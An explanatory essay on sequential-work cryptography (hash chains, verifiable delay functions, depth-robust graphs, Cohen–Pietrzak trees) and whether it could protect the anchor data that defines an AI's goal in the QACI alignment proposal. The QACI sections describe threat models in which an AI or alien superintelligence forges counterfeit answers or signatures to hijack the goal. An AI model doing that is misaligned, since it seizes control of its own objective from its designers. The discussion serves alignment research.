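# Sequential-work cryptography as protection against forged inputs to an AI's goal

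## Background: computing work, elapsed time and cryptographic proof

Sequential-work cryptography deals with computations that cannot be sped up by adding more machines. It provides short proofs that someone carried out a long series of steps, one after another, starting from a given input. Cryptographers developed these proofs for timestamping documents, running public lotteries and organising blockchains. The proofs are also relevant to AI safety. Some proposals define an AI's goal by pointing to a particular piece of data in the world, called the anchor. A forger who produced a suitable anchor before the honest party did could take control of the AI's goal. The open question is whether requiring a long chain of slow steps could stop that forger, even one with enormous computing power.

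Suppose an inventor feeds the text of a design into such a chain, which takes a year to compute, and presents the result today. The result is evidence that somebody had the design at least a year ago, so it gives the design a *minimum age*. Now suppose instead that the inventor's document quotes a headline from this morning's newspaper. Nobody could have written that document yesterday, so the headline gives it *freshness*, meaning that the document is no older than the headline. Much of what follows depends on the distinction between minimum age and freshness.

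### Minimum age and freshness

Freshness is the easier property to obtain. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024), a short guide to dating digital records, gives the example of kidnappers who photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper. Software projects use a similar method. In *Qubes Canary 048* (2026), a signed statement, the security team of the Qubes OS operating system declares that it has received no warrants. The team included headlines from Der Spiegel, the New York Times and the BBC, and an identifier from the Bitcoin blockchain, to show that it had not written a series of such statements in advance.

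Headlines are imperfect for this purpose because an editor knows them early and a reader can sometimes guess them. Cryptographers prefer a randomness beacon, a public service that emits fresh values nobody could have known beforehand. *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (Onofri, Shternshis and colleagues, 2026) describes a beacon built from the rises and falls of cryptocurrency prices. The paper measures unpredictability in bits. A source carries 512 bits for a given observer if that observer's best guess has at most a 1 in 2^512 chance of being right. By the paper's estimates, trading on the Binance exchange would have supported a new beacon value every five minutes throughout 2025.

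Minimum age is harder to prove. Starling Lab describes two working methods, a signature from a trusted timestamping service and an entry in the Bitcoin blockchain, but both depend on other people's records. *Publicly Verifiable Proofs of Sequential Work* (Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, 2013) explains how a long computation can avoid this dependence. A party with a document D starts computing a slow function g on it. If g takes about N units of time, the value g(D) is evidence that the party had D at least N units ago, and the party need not tell anyone about D in the meantime. An honest party must be able to finish in about N units, and a cheat must not be able to finish much sooner. Checking the answer should also take far less time than computing it.

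An example with dates shows the difference between the two properties. Suppose a beacon publishes a random value on 1 March. Somebody combines that value with a document and starts a computation that takes ten days on the fastest existing hardware, and the finished proof appears on 31 March. Somebody must have had the document by 21 March, because the computation takes at least ten days. Nobody could have started before the beacon published its value on 1 March, so no valid proof existed before 11 March.

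Without the beacon value, the bound of 11 March disappears, because the same person could have run the ten-day computation years earlier and kept the proof. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova (2026), in *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*, describe this weakness in verifiable delay functions, which are slow to compute, quick to check and have exactly one valid output per input. If the input depends only on a message the forger chooses, the forger can begin as soon as the message exists, and the finished proof looks the same whenever the work took place. A timestamp on the proof does not help, since it records when the proof was published, not when the computation began. This matters for an anchor because a forger wants to be early, and a minimum age alone does not set an earliest date.

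Neither property shows who did the work. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova treat authorship as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, such as a signature key tied to a person, because a stranger's proof passes the same check as the honest party's.

### Total work and parallel time

How long a computation takes depends on how much of the work can be divided among machines. Suppose a search has to test a million keys, and each test takes one second. One machine would need about eleven and a half days, but a million machines testing one key each would need one second.

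Now suppose a machine has to put a value through a scrambling procedure, then put the result through the same procedure, and so on for a million rounds, again at one second per round. The job would still take eleven and a half days with a million machines, because each round needs the previous round's result before it can begin.

*Total work* is the number of operations a job requires, which is a million for both jobs. *Parallel time* is the number of steps that must follow one another when many processors share the job. It is one step for the keys and a million for the repeated scrambling. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) defines the terms in almost the same way, with total time as the time on a single processor and parallel time as the time on p processors working together.

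A computation that looks sequential may still be possible to do in parallel. Adding up a million numbers in order takes 999,999 additions, but half a million machines can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in twenty rounds. Anyone relying on a computation to be sequential needs a reason to think that no such rearrangement exists. Even then, extra processors can usually speed up the individual steps. Boneh and colleagues note that this is somewhat true of a single round of scrambling, so they require only that a cheat cannot finish in *significantly* fewer steps than an honest party.

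### The terms of a security claim

The usual scrambling procedure is a *hash function*. It turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one letter gives an output with no visible relation to the old one. A good hash function is also collision-resistant, which means nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Repeated hashing is the simplest slow computation. Boneh and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that nobody can run 2^40 (about a trillion) rounds of SHA-256 within seconds, even on specialised hardware.

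To prove anything about such a chain, cryptographers often replace the real hash function with an ideal one, called a *random oracle*. The oracle picks a random output the first time it receives an input and returns the same output whenever that input is repeated. The only way to learn an output is to submit the input. Mahmoody and colleagues measure total work as the number of queries to the oracle, and parallel time as the number of rounds of queries. Each round may contain many queries at once but may use only the answers from earlier rounds. In this setting one can prove that repeated hashing is sequential, because the input to each later query is the oracle's previous answer, a random string that the forger does not know until the oracle returns it.

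No real hash function is a random oracle. SHA-256, for example, is a short public program that anyone can study for a shortcut. Mahmoody and colleagues acknowledge that some artificial schemes are provably secure with a random oracle but provably insecure when any real hash function replaces it. They still find it reasonable to conjecture that functions such as SHA-256 are highly sequential, and most cryptographers agree.

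The *security parameter*, λ, is a number, usually a length in bits, that sets how hard a scheme should be to break. Increasing λ makes slightly more work for honest users and should make vastly more for attackers. A probability is *negligible* if it shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of λ as λ grows. *Slow and Steady* (2026), a paper on delays in blockchains, uses the formal definition, in which a function f is negligible if, for every natural number c, |f(λ)| < λ^(−c) for all sufficiently large λ. For example, the chance of guessing a random λ-bit string on the first attempt is 2^(−λ), which is negligible, while a chance of 1/λ³ is not.

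The number of processors is also measured by how it grows with λ. A *polynomial* number grows like some fixed power of λ, and an *exponential* number grows like 2^λ. With λ = 256, λ³ is about 17 million machines, a very large data centre, while 2^λ is about 10^77, which nobody could build. The line between the two is a mathematical convenience rather than a limit on what can be built, since the polynomial λ^20 is already more than 10^48 machines at the same λ. A proof against every polynomial number of processors therefore covers forgers with far more machines than anyone could realistically have. But the proof concerns what happens as λ grows, so checking whether 256 bits are enough for a particular scheme takes a separate calculation.

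A *theorem* is a statement that somebody has proved, while a *security assumption* is one that cryptographers believe because attempts to refute it have failed. Most results in the field combine the two. For example, Mahmoody and colleagues prove that their scheme is secure if collision-resistant hash functions exist and if some hash functions are inherently sequential. This implication is a theorem, but the assumptions remain unproved. Sur (2022) explains in *Single-Query Verifiable Proof-of-Sequential-Work* that cryptographers consider a problem hard when nobody has yet found an efficient algorithm for it.

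On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had been there all along. The companies named no algorithms, so their statement gives no reason to doubt any particular sequential function, but it shows that an assumption can look sound for years and still be false. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, published a day earlier by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), who also co-founded an encryption company, argues that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and to change in response to discoveries. An absence of known attacks is weaker evidence, since it may only mean that few people have looked.

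### Ordinary proof of work

Bitcoin's *proof of work*, the best-known cryptographic evidence of effort, measures total work. Participants called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. Each miner tries one number after another, hashing it with the block's other data, until a hash falls below a target. The hash in the Qubes statement begins with nineteen hexadecimal zeros. A random hash does so about once in 7.6 × 10^22 attempts, so anyone who sees this one can conclude that the miners made an enormous number of attempts.

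Like the million keys, those tries don't depend on one another's results, so twice as many machines find a block in half the time on average. According to *Proofs of Sequential Work*, the difficulty of the search therefore has to follow the number of participants and the speed of their equipment, and Bitcoin keeps adjusting it so that a block appears about every ten minutes. Without this adjustment, a newcomer with a vast number of machines would produce blocks faster.

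For some purposes this does no harm. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor originally proposed proof of work to deter spam by requiring computation for each e-mail. The total amount of computation deters the spammer, and Mahmoody and colleagues observe that sequential work would be pointless there, because a spammer with many messages can compute their proofs in parallel.

A timestamp needs work that can't be finished much sooner by adding machines. If a forger can spread a year's computation over a network of hijacked computers and finish in hours, the proof still shows that a year's worth of computation was done, but the input may be only hours old. With sequential work, extra machines help the forger little, and the time needed depends on how fast a single chain of steps can be run. That speed differs between processors, so the number of steps alone doesn't establish how many days have passed. Mahmoody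 and colleagues expect the difference in speed between a fast processor and a slow one to be easier to estimate than the difference between one machine and a million.

### Three kinds of forger

A forger with enough processors can do every independent part of a job at once. The usual definitions allow the forger any polynomial number of processors, plus time to prepare before the input appears. An exponential number would defeat the proofs because, as Sur points out, the forger could try every possible proof at once and keep one that passes the check.

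A forger with a quantum computer can query a hash function on many inputs in superposition, which speeds up some searches and breaks some widely used codes. But Blocki, Lee and Zhou (2020) proved in *On the Security of Proofs of Sequential Work in a Post-Quantum World* that, for repeated hashing with a random oracle, an attacker who makes even large batches of quantum queries in every round has only a negligible probability of completing a chain of T hashes in T − 1 rounds.

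Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, all the outcomes of a quantum event occur, each in a branch with its own weight, so a forger could have copies in many branches. If the forger used a quantum random-number generator to choose the proof, some copy would guess correctly without doing the sequential steps, but the branches where this happened would have a tiny combined weight.

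## How a piece of data can fix an AI's goal, and how a forger could capture it

A forged anchor can redirect an AI only if the AI's goal depends on an anchor, and today's AI systems have no such goal. The Question-Answer Counterfactual Interval, or QACI, is a proposal for building an AI with one. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson (2023) set out its mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Both worked at Orthogonal, a European non-profit that Leake founded to research AI alignment.

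Writing as carado, Leake describes the wider plan in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023). The plan requires a goal stated entirely in mathematics and an AI that takes such a goal and returns actions that pursue it. Leake wants the goal in mathematics because an AI's concepts may change as it learns, which could change the meaning of a goal stated in human words. Nobody knows how to write human values as a formula, so QACI's formula instead uses a piece of data to identify a particular person and refers to what that person would have said.

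### From a random file to a goal

Leake (2023) explains the procedure in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a conversation between fictional characters. Before the AI exists, somebody's computer generates a file of random bits, perhaps several gigabytes in size, called the question blob. The person reads it immediately. It is noise, but if it had contained a readable question, the person would have followed their policy of working on it for the next week or so and then saving an answer in a recognisable form.

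The AI's goal refers to this answer, which the person never wrote. The formula replaces the random file in the world with another of the same length, containing something like "return a good scoring of actions" padded with zeros. It then works out what the person would answer in the altered world. That answer is a piece of mathematics that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1. The AI looks for a high-scoring action, returns it and halts. Leake imagines the action as a single Linux command, most likely one that builds and launches a better AI.

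A week is short for such a task, so the answer may contain another call to the same formula, with notes for the next copy of the person. Copies can work in long chains, or in networks where several of them do the same step in case an accident stops one from finishing.

Leake placed the interval before the AI's launch because an AI that asked a living person for instructions could manipulate them into giving easy ones. It cannot influence a week that is already over. The formula has one fixed value, and the AI's task is to guess that value as well as it can. A forger can succeed without influencing the person, by making the formula find a different file or a different answer.

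### How the formula finds a blob

The formula contains no name, date or address. It covers every universe a computer could simulate, giving less weight to those with longer starting descriptions, and must identify the file somewhere among them. A *world-state* is a complete description of one universe at one moment.

Suppose a world-state were only twelve bits long, 0010 1101 0100, and the blob were 1101. A program f that reads the fifth to eighth bits returns the blob, together with the other eight bits. A second program, g, combines any four bits with the other eight to rebuild a world-state. Given 0000 and the same eight bits, it produces 0010 0000 0100, the same world with a different blob in it. A real f would do the same job, but it would have to work out the contents of a computer's memory from the state of the surrounding matter. Leake and Persson use this pair of programs to turn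 "what if the question had been different?" into a calculation.

Whatever replacement g inserts, f must find it again and return everything else unchanged. Many pairs of programs pass this test, so the formula weighs them. In simplified form, the weight of a location is

simplicity of f and g × mass of the world-state × shared past ÷ running time

averaged over all possible replacement blobs. In the authors' sketch of simplicity, each extra bit in the shortest description of the two programs divides their weight by four. The *mass* of a world-state is the share that the formula assigns to it among possible futures. The shared past measures how much history the original and altered worlds have in common, which counts against a g that changes the file by rewriting the preceding century.

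The size of the blob matters because four given bits turn up at any chosen position in one random world out of sixteen, but several gigabytes of given bits almost never turn up by chance. A program that contained the whole blob could "find" it anywhere, but it would be as long as the blob and would lose almost all its weight. The programs with most weight are therefore short ones that read the blob from the world. If the question and answer programs share information, such as how to read a particular laptop's memory, the formula counts it only once. This favours finding the answer in the same way as the question.

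Leake and Persson would create two more blobs, called observations, one before the question and one after it but before the AI's launch. Each might hold a copy of Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's code and an explanation of QACI. The formula searches the universe's history for the first observation, then searches that observation's future for the question and the second observation. It accepts only combinations in which the second observation lies more in the question's future than the question lies in the second observation's future. Leake calls this test "a bit hacky".

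The formula rejects any question that precedes the first observation, so the observation sets an earliest date for the question, much as a newspaper in a hostage photograph sets an earliest date for the photograph. But the newspaper appears in the photograph, whereas the random question contains nothing from the first observation. The formula determines which came first from its model of the universe's whole history, which no human checker can consult.

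### Naive and adversarial mislocation

Leake distinguishes two ways the formula could identify the wrong data. In a *naive mislocation*, it picks out matching bits that nobody put there, for example in a random fluctuation of matter. The final score is a weighted average over all the locations found, so Leake hopes that such errors will be noise that the correct locations outweigh.

In an *adversarial mislocation*, somebody has deliberately arranged matching bits. Leake expects this mostly from alien superintelligences and from AIs built on Earth, including some that QACI itself might produce. Averaging gives much less protection here, because one forger's counterfeits can all push the goal in the same direction.

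Answers are especially vulnerable to forgery. An AI launched some time after the interval could fill every region of space it can reach with counterfeit answers, each describing a goal that suits the AI, while the real answer might be a single file on one disk.

The first defence is a *closest-in-time rule*. For each pair of programs, the formula counts only the matching world-state with the greatest mass, and mass declines with time. In the sketch, it is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, so a copy ten times further into the future has about a hundredth of the mass. If the same programs would find both the honest answer and the later copies, the copies are ignored, however many there are.

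The rule compares only matches that the same programs find, so a forger may be able to avoid the comparison. Suppose the forger stores counterfeits in an unusual format that a different and simpler program can read. That program never finds the honest answer, so the rule doesn't compare the two directly, and the counterfeit enters the average with its own weight. Being late may reduce that weight by a factor of a hundred, but a description only four bits shorter increases it by a factor of 256. Leake says only that the rule *hopefully* picks out enough honest answers to dominate the total. Mass also depends on a world-state's quantum weight, so the state with the greatest mass need not be the earliest.

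More seriously, the rule favours whoever is early. The search for the first observation starts at the beginning of the universe, so a civilisation that had produced the same data a billion years ago would be found first. The search for an answer starts when the question is asked. If a forger's answer were already stored on a disk, it would have far more mass than an answer that took a person a week to write. The rule therefore helps against later copies, but something else has to stop a forger from preparing answers in advance.

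### The expensive signature

Leake and Persson give that job to a signature. They assume a function called ExpensiveHash, which turns any string into a very long one, and define

Sign(π, k) = ExpensiveHash(π ‖ k) ‖ π

Here π is the text of the answer, k is the question that the person received, and ‖ joins two strings. The formula searches only for answers in this signed form. The signature is 2^31 bits long, about 268 megabytes. According to the paper, if that length were not enough, something would be fundamentally wrong with the scheme and no manageable length would help.

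Leake's dialogue explains the purpose of cryptographic signing, which one reader commenting on the formalization could not see. Without a signature, the formula would return whichever answers are easiest to find, and short strings are easy to find everywhere. The signature adds hundreds of megabytes of random-looking data to even a one-word answer, so the signed file is hard to find anywhere except where somebody computed it.

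Unlike an ordinary digital signature, QACI's has no secret key. Anyone who can compute ExpensiveHash can sign any answer to any question, so the protection depends on who has the resources to compute it.

Leake and Persson state three conditions for the function:

- It must be too expensive for the AI to compute in any way, including by "superintelligently clever tricks", yet cheap enough for the makers to compute outside the AI. Their example is a function that requires quantum computation, with the AI restricted to classical computers.
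- It must take longer to compute than the correct versions of f and g could afford to run. Otherwise f could invent an answer and compute the signature itself, without reading anything from the world.
- It should tend to be collision-resistant, so that two different answers do not share a signature.

They do not name a function that meets these conditions, and they hope to find a more formal definition that checks that neither the AI nor the locating programs computed the hash. The second condition is also a matter of degree in the formula as written, because the weight is divided by the running time. Programs that take a thousand times as long get a thousandth of the weight, which a somewhat shorter description can offset. Leake lists the function among QACI's open problems and suggests a possible replacement, which would require f and g to be agents that are trying to locate the blob in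 the intended way.

Another problem is that the input to the hash is predictable. In the first call to the formula, k is the fixed sentence asking for a scoring of actions. The designers choose it in advance, and anyone who has read the plan could guess it. A forger who could compute ExpensiveHash could therefore sign an answer to that question years before the random file existed. Delay functions have the same weakness, as Yesmukhanov and Tlessova point out. In the dialogue, Leake suggests hashing the answer together with some information "highly entangled with our world-state", which would prevent early signing if nobody could predict it. The formalization uses the question in place of that information.

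### What an anchor would need

The threats and defences in QACI imply four requirements for a safe anchor.

- Nobody else may have produced it earlier. The random question has the best protection, because a forger cannot copy it before it exists and would have to guess several gigabytes correctly. The observations depend on being too large and too particular to have occurred before. A signed answer depends on the cost of the signature.
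- The AI must be unable to compute it. Otherwise the AI that is supposed to pursue the goal, or a successor, could manufacture answers that it finds easier to satisfy.
- A simple program must be able to recognise it. QACI's formula compares strings bit by bit, so it needs to know exactly which string to look for. A function with one output per input suits this better than a proof that can take several valid forms.
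- Later copies must not outweigh it, even if a forger makes an enormous number of them in formats that are easy to read.

Sequential work mainly affects the first requirement. If computing the signature took a year of successive steps on the fastest available hardware, and its input included a fresh beacon value, a forger could not have a signed answer ready until a year after that value appeared.

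The second requirement is different, because ExpensiveHash has to be feasible for one party to compute but not for the other, and sequential work slows everyone. A chain of steps that takes the makers a week also takes a week for an AI with the same processor.

A long chain also delays the honest answer, because the signed file does not exist until the last step finishes. If a forger and the honest person start at the same moment, whoever has the faster chip finishes first, and the closest-in-time rule then favours that person's file.

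The quantum suggestion creates the intended asymmetry as long as the makers control the AI's hardware, but it doesn't protect against an alien civilisation or a later AI that has its own quantum computer. Slowness could help with the second condition, because a slow function penalises a program f that computes signatures for itself. Sequential steps have no special value there, though, because the formula counts every step f takes, and any function requiring a large amount of total work would do as well.

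### Faked settings and other objections

A powerful enough civilisation could forge the data by simulating the entire setting, rather than planting a file in the real world. The simulation would include a computer, a person, both observations, and a question and answer of the forger's choosing. The events would happen in the right order, and the simulated makers would sign the answer. Requiring sequential work would force the forger's computer to carry out the steps, but the simulated clock could show any date the forger liked. The forger would still need to know or guess the blobs, and Leake leaves open whether many-worlds physics would let aliens forge any of them.

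Leake and Persson have several ideas about this but little confidence in them. Leake hopes that the people consulted through QACI will work out a decision theory that removes the worry. To combine the scores from different locations, Leake and Persson consider Rose, a bargaining method by a researcher known as Diffractor that is meant to make it harder to win concessions for one set of preferences by threatening another. They also consider tying the locations more closely to the AI's own code or action, but they are unsure this would help with the failures that concern them most. Another idea is to give the AI a goal about whole worlds, so that it gives less weight to those where it is inside a hijacked simulation and can steer very little. They do not know how to arrange that, or whether it would work.

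Leake also suggests replacing the fixed observations with something the AI can look up piece by piece, such as the internet. A forger might then have to fake whatever the AI chose to consult. Leake thinks this might help against aliens, but the dialogue acknowledges that connecting the AI to the internet creates obvious security problems.

The counterfactual itself is open to doubt. In the dialogue, one character asks whether the definition of f and g is circular, and the reply is "well, yes and no". The definition leaves the two programs many degrees of freedom, "perhaps too much", though requiring a shared past narrows the choice. The formula always yields a definite result, but the altered world may not be the one its designers intended. Even in the intended altered world, somebody might launch a misaligned superintelligence during the week, which could then write the answer. Leake lists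 this problem as unsolved.

QACI also assumes an AI that will pursue whatever formula it receives. Orthogonal concedes that current AI technologies are not strong agents pursuing a coherent goal, and argues that a safe one needs a new design from the start. One commenter on the plan was not convinced that generally capable systems could viably take this form. Another argued that any part of an AI's understanding could drift, including its foundations of mathematics, so a mathematical goal would not stay fixed either. A member of Orthogonal defended using data as the target, arguing that strawberries and diamonds are hard to define in a way that survives a change in the AI's understanding of physics, while "pointing to pure information" should depend less on physics. This argument addresses how to state a goal but not whether an AI would pursue it.

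*All we need is a pointer*, a 2024 defence of QACI, answers the common complaint that nobody could compute the formula. It argues that the AI does not have to run the formula, because the formula only has to identify the right values and a capable AI will work out what they are. A commenter noted that QACI research covers which goal would be safe but not how to make an AI pursue it robustly. Another asked how the scheme would handle a person like Mao Zedong, who may have had the wrong values or made disastrous mistakes with the right ones. An authentic anchor would identify such a person as reliably as it would a wise one.

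### Sequential work in the QACI papers, and QACI since 2023

Neither the formalization nor the dialogue mentions verifiable delay functions or proofs of sequential work. Their only concrete suggestion for making the signature hard to compute is quantum computation. The case for using sequential work here therefore comes from comparing what the cryptography provides with what QACI needs, not from either document.

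When Orthogonal announced itself, it called QACI its foremost agenda and expected significant progress within "months to years". Even then, Leake expected the plan to save no more than half of possible worlds, and perhaps no more than a tenth. Orthogonal also kept an index of QACI posts, with a separate heading for the blob location problem. A year later, *All we need is a pointer* still acknowledged "lots of problems" with the scheme.

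There is little public record of the work after that. In April 2026, the posts listed above the formalization on carado's author page on the forum LessWrong were about other subjects. In March 2026, a donation page for Orthogonal still included Leake's founding text. Neither page includes a new result or a notice that work on QACI has ended, so its current status is unclear.

The post at the top of that list, *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, addresses another form of the forger's problem. A *prior* is the weights that an AI gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. If those weights depend on simplicity, as they do in QACI, a simple hypothesis might contain an agent that shapes its predictions to manipulate the AI or its user. Leake calls this "a strong crux of the goal-design part of alignment". The post keeps the idea of consulting a counterfactual version of the user's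 past self, but models the user through their beliefs instead of arbitrary programs. In conversation with the AI, the user could make formal claims about their likely behaviour, which the AI would use to rule out hypotheses. Leake describes most of the mathematics as pseudomath, a sketch of principles that somebody still has to make precise.

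## Hash chains and proofs of sequential work

An expensive signature holds a forger back only if nobody can shorten the computation behind it. The simplest candidate is repeated hashing, which produces a *hash chain*:

x → H(x) → H(H(x)) → … → H^N(x)

Here H^N(x) stands for the value after N hashes.

### Why every link needs its own round

With a random oracle, computing each link requires the oracle's previous answer, so the only way to skip a round is to guess that answer. If outputs are 256 bits long, a billion processors making one guess each at the same time have about one chance in 10^68 of guessing correctly. Computing N links therefore takes N successive rounds of queries, except with a tiny probability.

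Mahmoody and colleagues prove a broader version, which they need because their scheme hashes several earlier values together. The forger may build any sequence of strings in which each string contains the hash of the one before it, possibly surrounded by other data. Blocki and colleagues call this an *H-sequence*. The proof shows that each round can lengthen the longest such sequence among the forger's queries by only one link, unless one of the oracle's random answers happens to match part of a string the forger has already submitted. Ignoring some smaller factors, a forger without a quantum computer has a chance of about q²/2^λ of completing T links in T − 1 rounds, where q is the total number of queries and λ is the output length. With 256-bit outputs, a forger who makes 2^80 queries still has a chance below 2^−80.

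Mahmoody and colleagues state the sequentiality assumption for real hash functions as a game. The forger must name the last string of the sequence before the deadline but may reveal the rest later.

### The sequentiality game

A general definition has to cover forgers who prepare in advance and functions other than hash chains. Boneh and colleagues give one as a game with four steps.

1. A setup algorithm takes the security parameter λ and the delay t, and publishes the function's parameters, pp.
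2. The forger's first algorithm, A₀, studies the parameters and saves any information it likes, L.
3. The game draws a random input x.
4. The forger's second algorithm, A₁, receives L, pp and x, and outputs a value.

The forger wins if this value is the function's correct output for x. The function is *(p, σ)-sequential* if every pair of randomised algorithms A₀ and A₁ wins with at most negligible probability, where A₀ runs in total time polynomial in t and λ, and A₁ runs in parallel time σ(t) on at most p(t) processors.

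"No pair" covers every possible strategy, including ones nobody has thought of, so testing cannot establish the property. Cryptographers have to prove it, as they can for a random oracle, or assume it.

A₀'s preparation time is polynomial in t and can be far longer than t, so A₀ can evaluate the function on many inputs and store the results. This doesn't help if the input is fresh, because the game draws x only after A₀ has finished. The definition doesn't protect a predictable input, such as the fixed sentence in QACI's first call, because A₁ can look up the answer A₀ stored.

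Mahmoody and colleagues require only that even the most likely input have a negligible chance of being the right one, so an input can be safe without being completely random. A contract that a forger knows in full except for a four-digit price fails this test, because the forger can start 10,000 chains, one for each possible price, and keep the one for the actual price.

The function σ(t) gives the time within which a forger must be unable to finish. It has to be smaller than t, since the honest party finishes in time t. For a chain of random-oracle queries it can be t − 1, the best possible value. Because real processors differ in speed, Boneh and colleagues consider σ(t) = (1 − ε)t with a small ε good enough for most uses. With ε = 0.1, a forger can't save more than a tenth of the honest party's time.

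The function p(t) limits the number of processors. If the property holds for every polynomial p, the function is called σ-sequential. The deadline then stays the same no matter how large a polynomial number of processors the forger uses.

A₁ wins by producing the output, even without a proof that it is correct. Boneh and colleagues chose this rule with lotteries in mind, where a cheat profits from learning the result early even if they can't convince anyone else of it.

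### Why a bare chain is slow to check

With a random oracle, a hash chain satisfies this definition. Its weakness is that the obvious way to check the final value is to recompute the whole chain. The prover, who computed the chain, can publish intermediate values so that several machines can check different segments in parallel. With a million such checkpoints in a chain of 2^40 links, each segment has about a million links, but the machines still have to compute about a trillion hashes in total.

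Checking a random sample of links doesn't work either (Zhang 2019, *Proofs of sequential work with unique proofs*). Suppose the checker can look up any value in the chain, and picks 100 links at random to confirm that each value is the hash of the one before. A cheating prover can invent the value halfway along the chain and compute both halves in parallel. Every link is then correct except the one leading into the invented value, which the checker is very unlikely to pick.

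A cheat who invents 1,000 values can split a chain of 2^40 links into 1,001 pieces, which a parallel computer can work on at the same time. This cuts a year-long computation to about nine hours. The 100 checks have less than one chance in ten million of finding any of the breaks.

### Depth-robust graphs

Mahmoody and colleagues solved this problem by giving each value more than one predecessor. Their prover works through a graph, a set of numbered nodes joined by arrows that always lead from a lower number to a higher one. The nodes with arrows into node v are its parents. Each node gets a label,

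ℓ_v = H(χ, v, labels of the parents of v)

where χ is the input whose age the prover wants to demonstrate. Including χ in every hash prevents the prover from reusing labels computed for another input. A hash chain is essentially the case where each node after the first has one parent.

A graph is *(e, d)-depth-robust* if removing any e nodes leaves a path through at least d others. A chain does badly by this measure because removing its middle node halves its longest path. In Zhang's example, a graph of five nodes has an arrow from each node to every later one. Removing any one node leaves a path through the other four, so a cheat who invents one label must still compute the other four in sequence.

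Connecting every pair of nodes is impractical in a large graph, since the last of a trillion nodes would have almost a trillion parents. Mahmoody and colleagues adapted a construction that Paul Erdős, Ronald Graham and Endre Szemerédi published in 1975, in which the number of parents per node grows only as (log N)³, where N is the number of nodes. For 2^40 nodes, this is still 64,000 parents per node, before any constant factor.

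The checker can't read a trillion labels, so the prover commits to them with a *Merkle tree*. The prover hashes the labels in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, remains. After sending the root, the prover can reveal any one label with the neighbouring hashes along its path to the root, 40 of them for 2^40 labels. The checker recomputes the path and compares the result with the root. The prover could reveal two different labels for the same node only by finding a collision in the hash function.

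In the complete protocol, the prover labels the graph and sends the root, and the checker then names some random nodes. For each one, the prover reveals its label and those of its parents, and the checker confirms that they fit together. A prover who invented many labels will probably have to reveal one that doesn't fit. If the prover invented only a few, depth-robustness guarantees a long path of nodes whose labels fit together. Those labels form an H-sequence, and the prover must have spent about one round on each.

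The checks don't show that the labels are *correct*, meaning the ones an honest prover would have computed. If a prover invents one label near the start, every label computed from it changes, but all the later labels can still be consistent with their parents. This is harmless in a proof of elapsed work, because the prover has avoided almost no work.

In Mahmoody and colleagues' scheme, the honest prover computes one set of hashes for the graph and another for the Merkle tree, which they acknowledge might let a cheat gain a factor of about two. The prover also has to store every label. Cohen and Pietrzak (2018), in *Simple Proofs of Sequential Work*, put the storage for a computation of about a day, or 2^42 steps, at roughly a petabyte. Their own construction needs about 10 kilobytes.

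### The Cohen–Pietrzak tree

Cohen and Pietrzak use one tree both to force the prover to work in sequence and to commit to the results. They start with a binary tree, in which each node above the bottom row has two children, and arrows lead from the leaves up to the root. Then, for each right-hand node on the path from a leaf to the root, they add an arrow from that node's left-hand sibling to the leaf.

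A tree with four leaves has seven nodes, which the prover labels in this order:

| Step | Node | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First leaf | ℓ₁ = H(χ, 1) |
| 2 | Second leaf | ℓ₂ = H(χ, 2, ℓ₁) |
| 3 | Parent of the first two leaves | ℓ₃ = H(χ, 3, ℓ₁, ℓ₂) |
| 4 | Third leaf | ℓ₄ = H(χ, 4, ℓ₃) |
| 5 | Fourth leaf | ℓ₅ = H(χ, 5, ℓ₃, ℓ₄) |
| 6 | Parent of the last two leaves | ℓ₆ = H(χ, 6, ℓ₄, ℓ₅) |
| 7 | Root | ℓ₇ = H(χ, 7, ℓ₃, ℓ₆) |

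In an ordinary Merkle tree, a parallel computer could label all four leaves at once, then both parents, then the root, and finish in three rounds. Here each label depends on the one before, so the computation takes seven rounds. Nobody can begin labeling the right half of the tree without the top label of the left half.

The prover sends the root, ℓ₇, and the checker replies with randomly chosen leaves. Suppose the checker picks the fourth leaf. The prover opens the path by revealing ℓ₅, ℓ₄ and ℓ₃. The checker confirms that ℓ₅ equals H(χ, 5, ℓ₃, ℓ₄) and computes ℓ₆ from ℓ₄ and ℓ₅. It then computes the root from ℓ₃ and ℓ₆ and compares it with the value received at the start. The check takes three hashes. The labels needed for the path always include the leaf's parents, so the extra arrows do not lengthen the proof.

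A cheat could invent ℓ₃ and work on both halves at once, labelling nodes 1 and 4 in the first round, nodes 2 and 5 in the second, node 6 in the third and the root in the fourth. This takes four rounds instead of seven. But if the checker picks either of the first two leaves, the cheat has to reveal labels that hash to the invented ℓ₃, and cannot find any. One random challenge therefore exposes the cheat half the time, and the cheat escapes twenty challenges about once in a million attempts.

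The tree is not depth-robust, since removing node 3 leaves a path of only four nodes. It still works because the invented labels that save the most time are also the easiest to detect. An invented label high in the tree invalidates the path from every leaf below it, whereas an invented value in a bare chain invalidates only one link.

Cohen and Pietrzak prove this for trees of every size. A node is bad if its label doesn't follow from its parents' labels. If every bad node is removed along with everything below it, a single path still runs through all the remaining nodes. If node 3 is bad, nodes 1 and 2 are removed too, and the path is 4, 5, 6, 7. If only the third leaf, node 4, is bad, the path is 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7. A cheat must spend a round on each node of this path, so it can skip a large share of the work only if a large share of the nodes is removed. A random challenge then lands on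 a removed leaf with a probability at least as large as that share.

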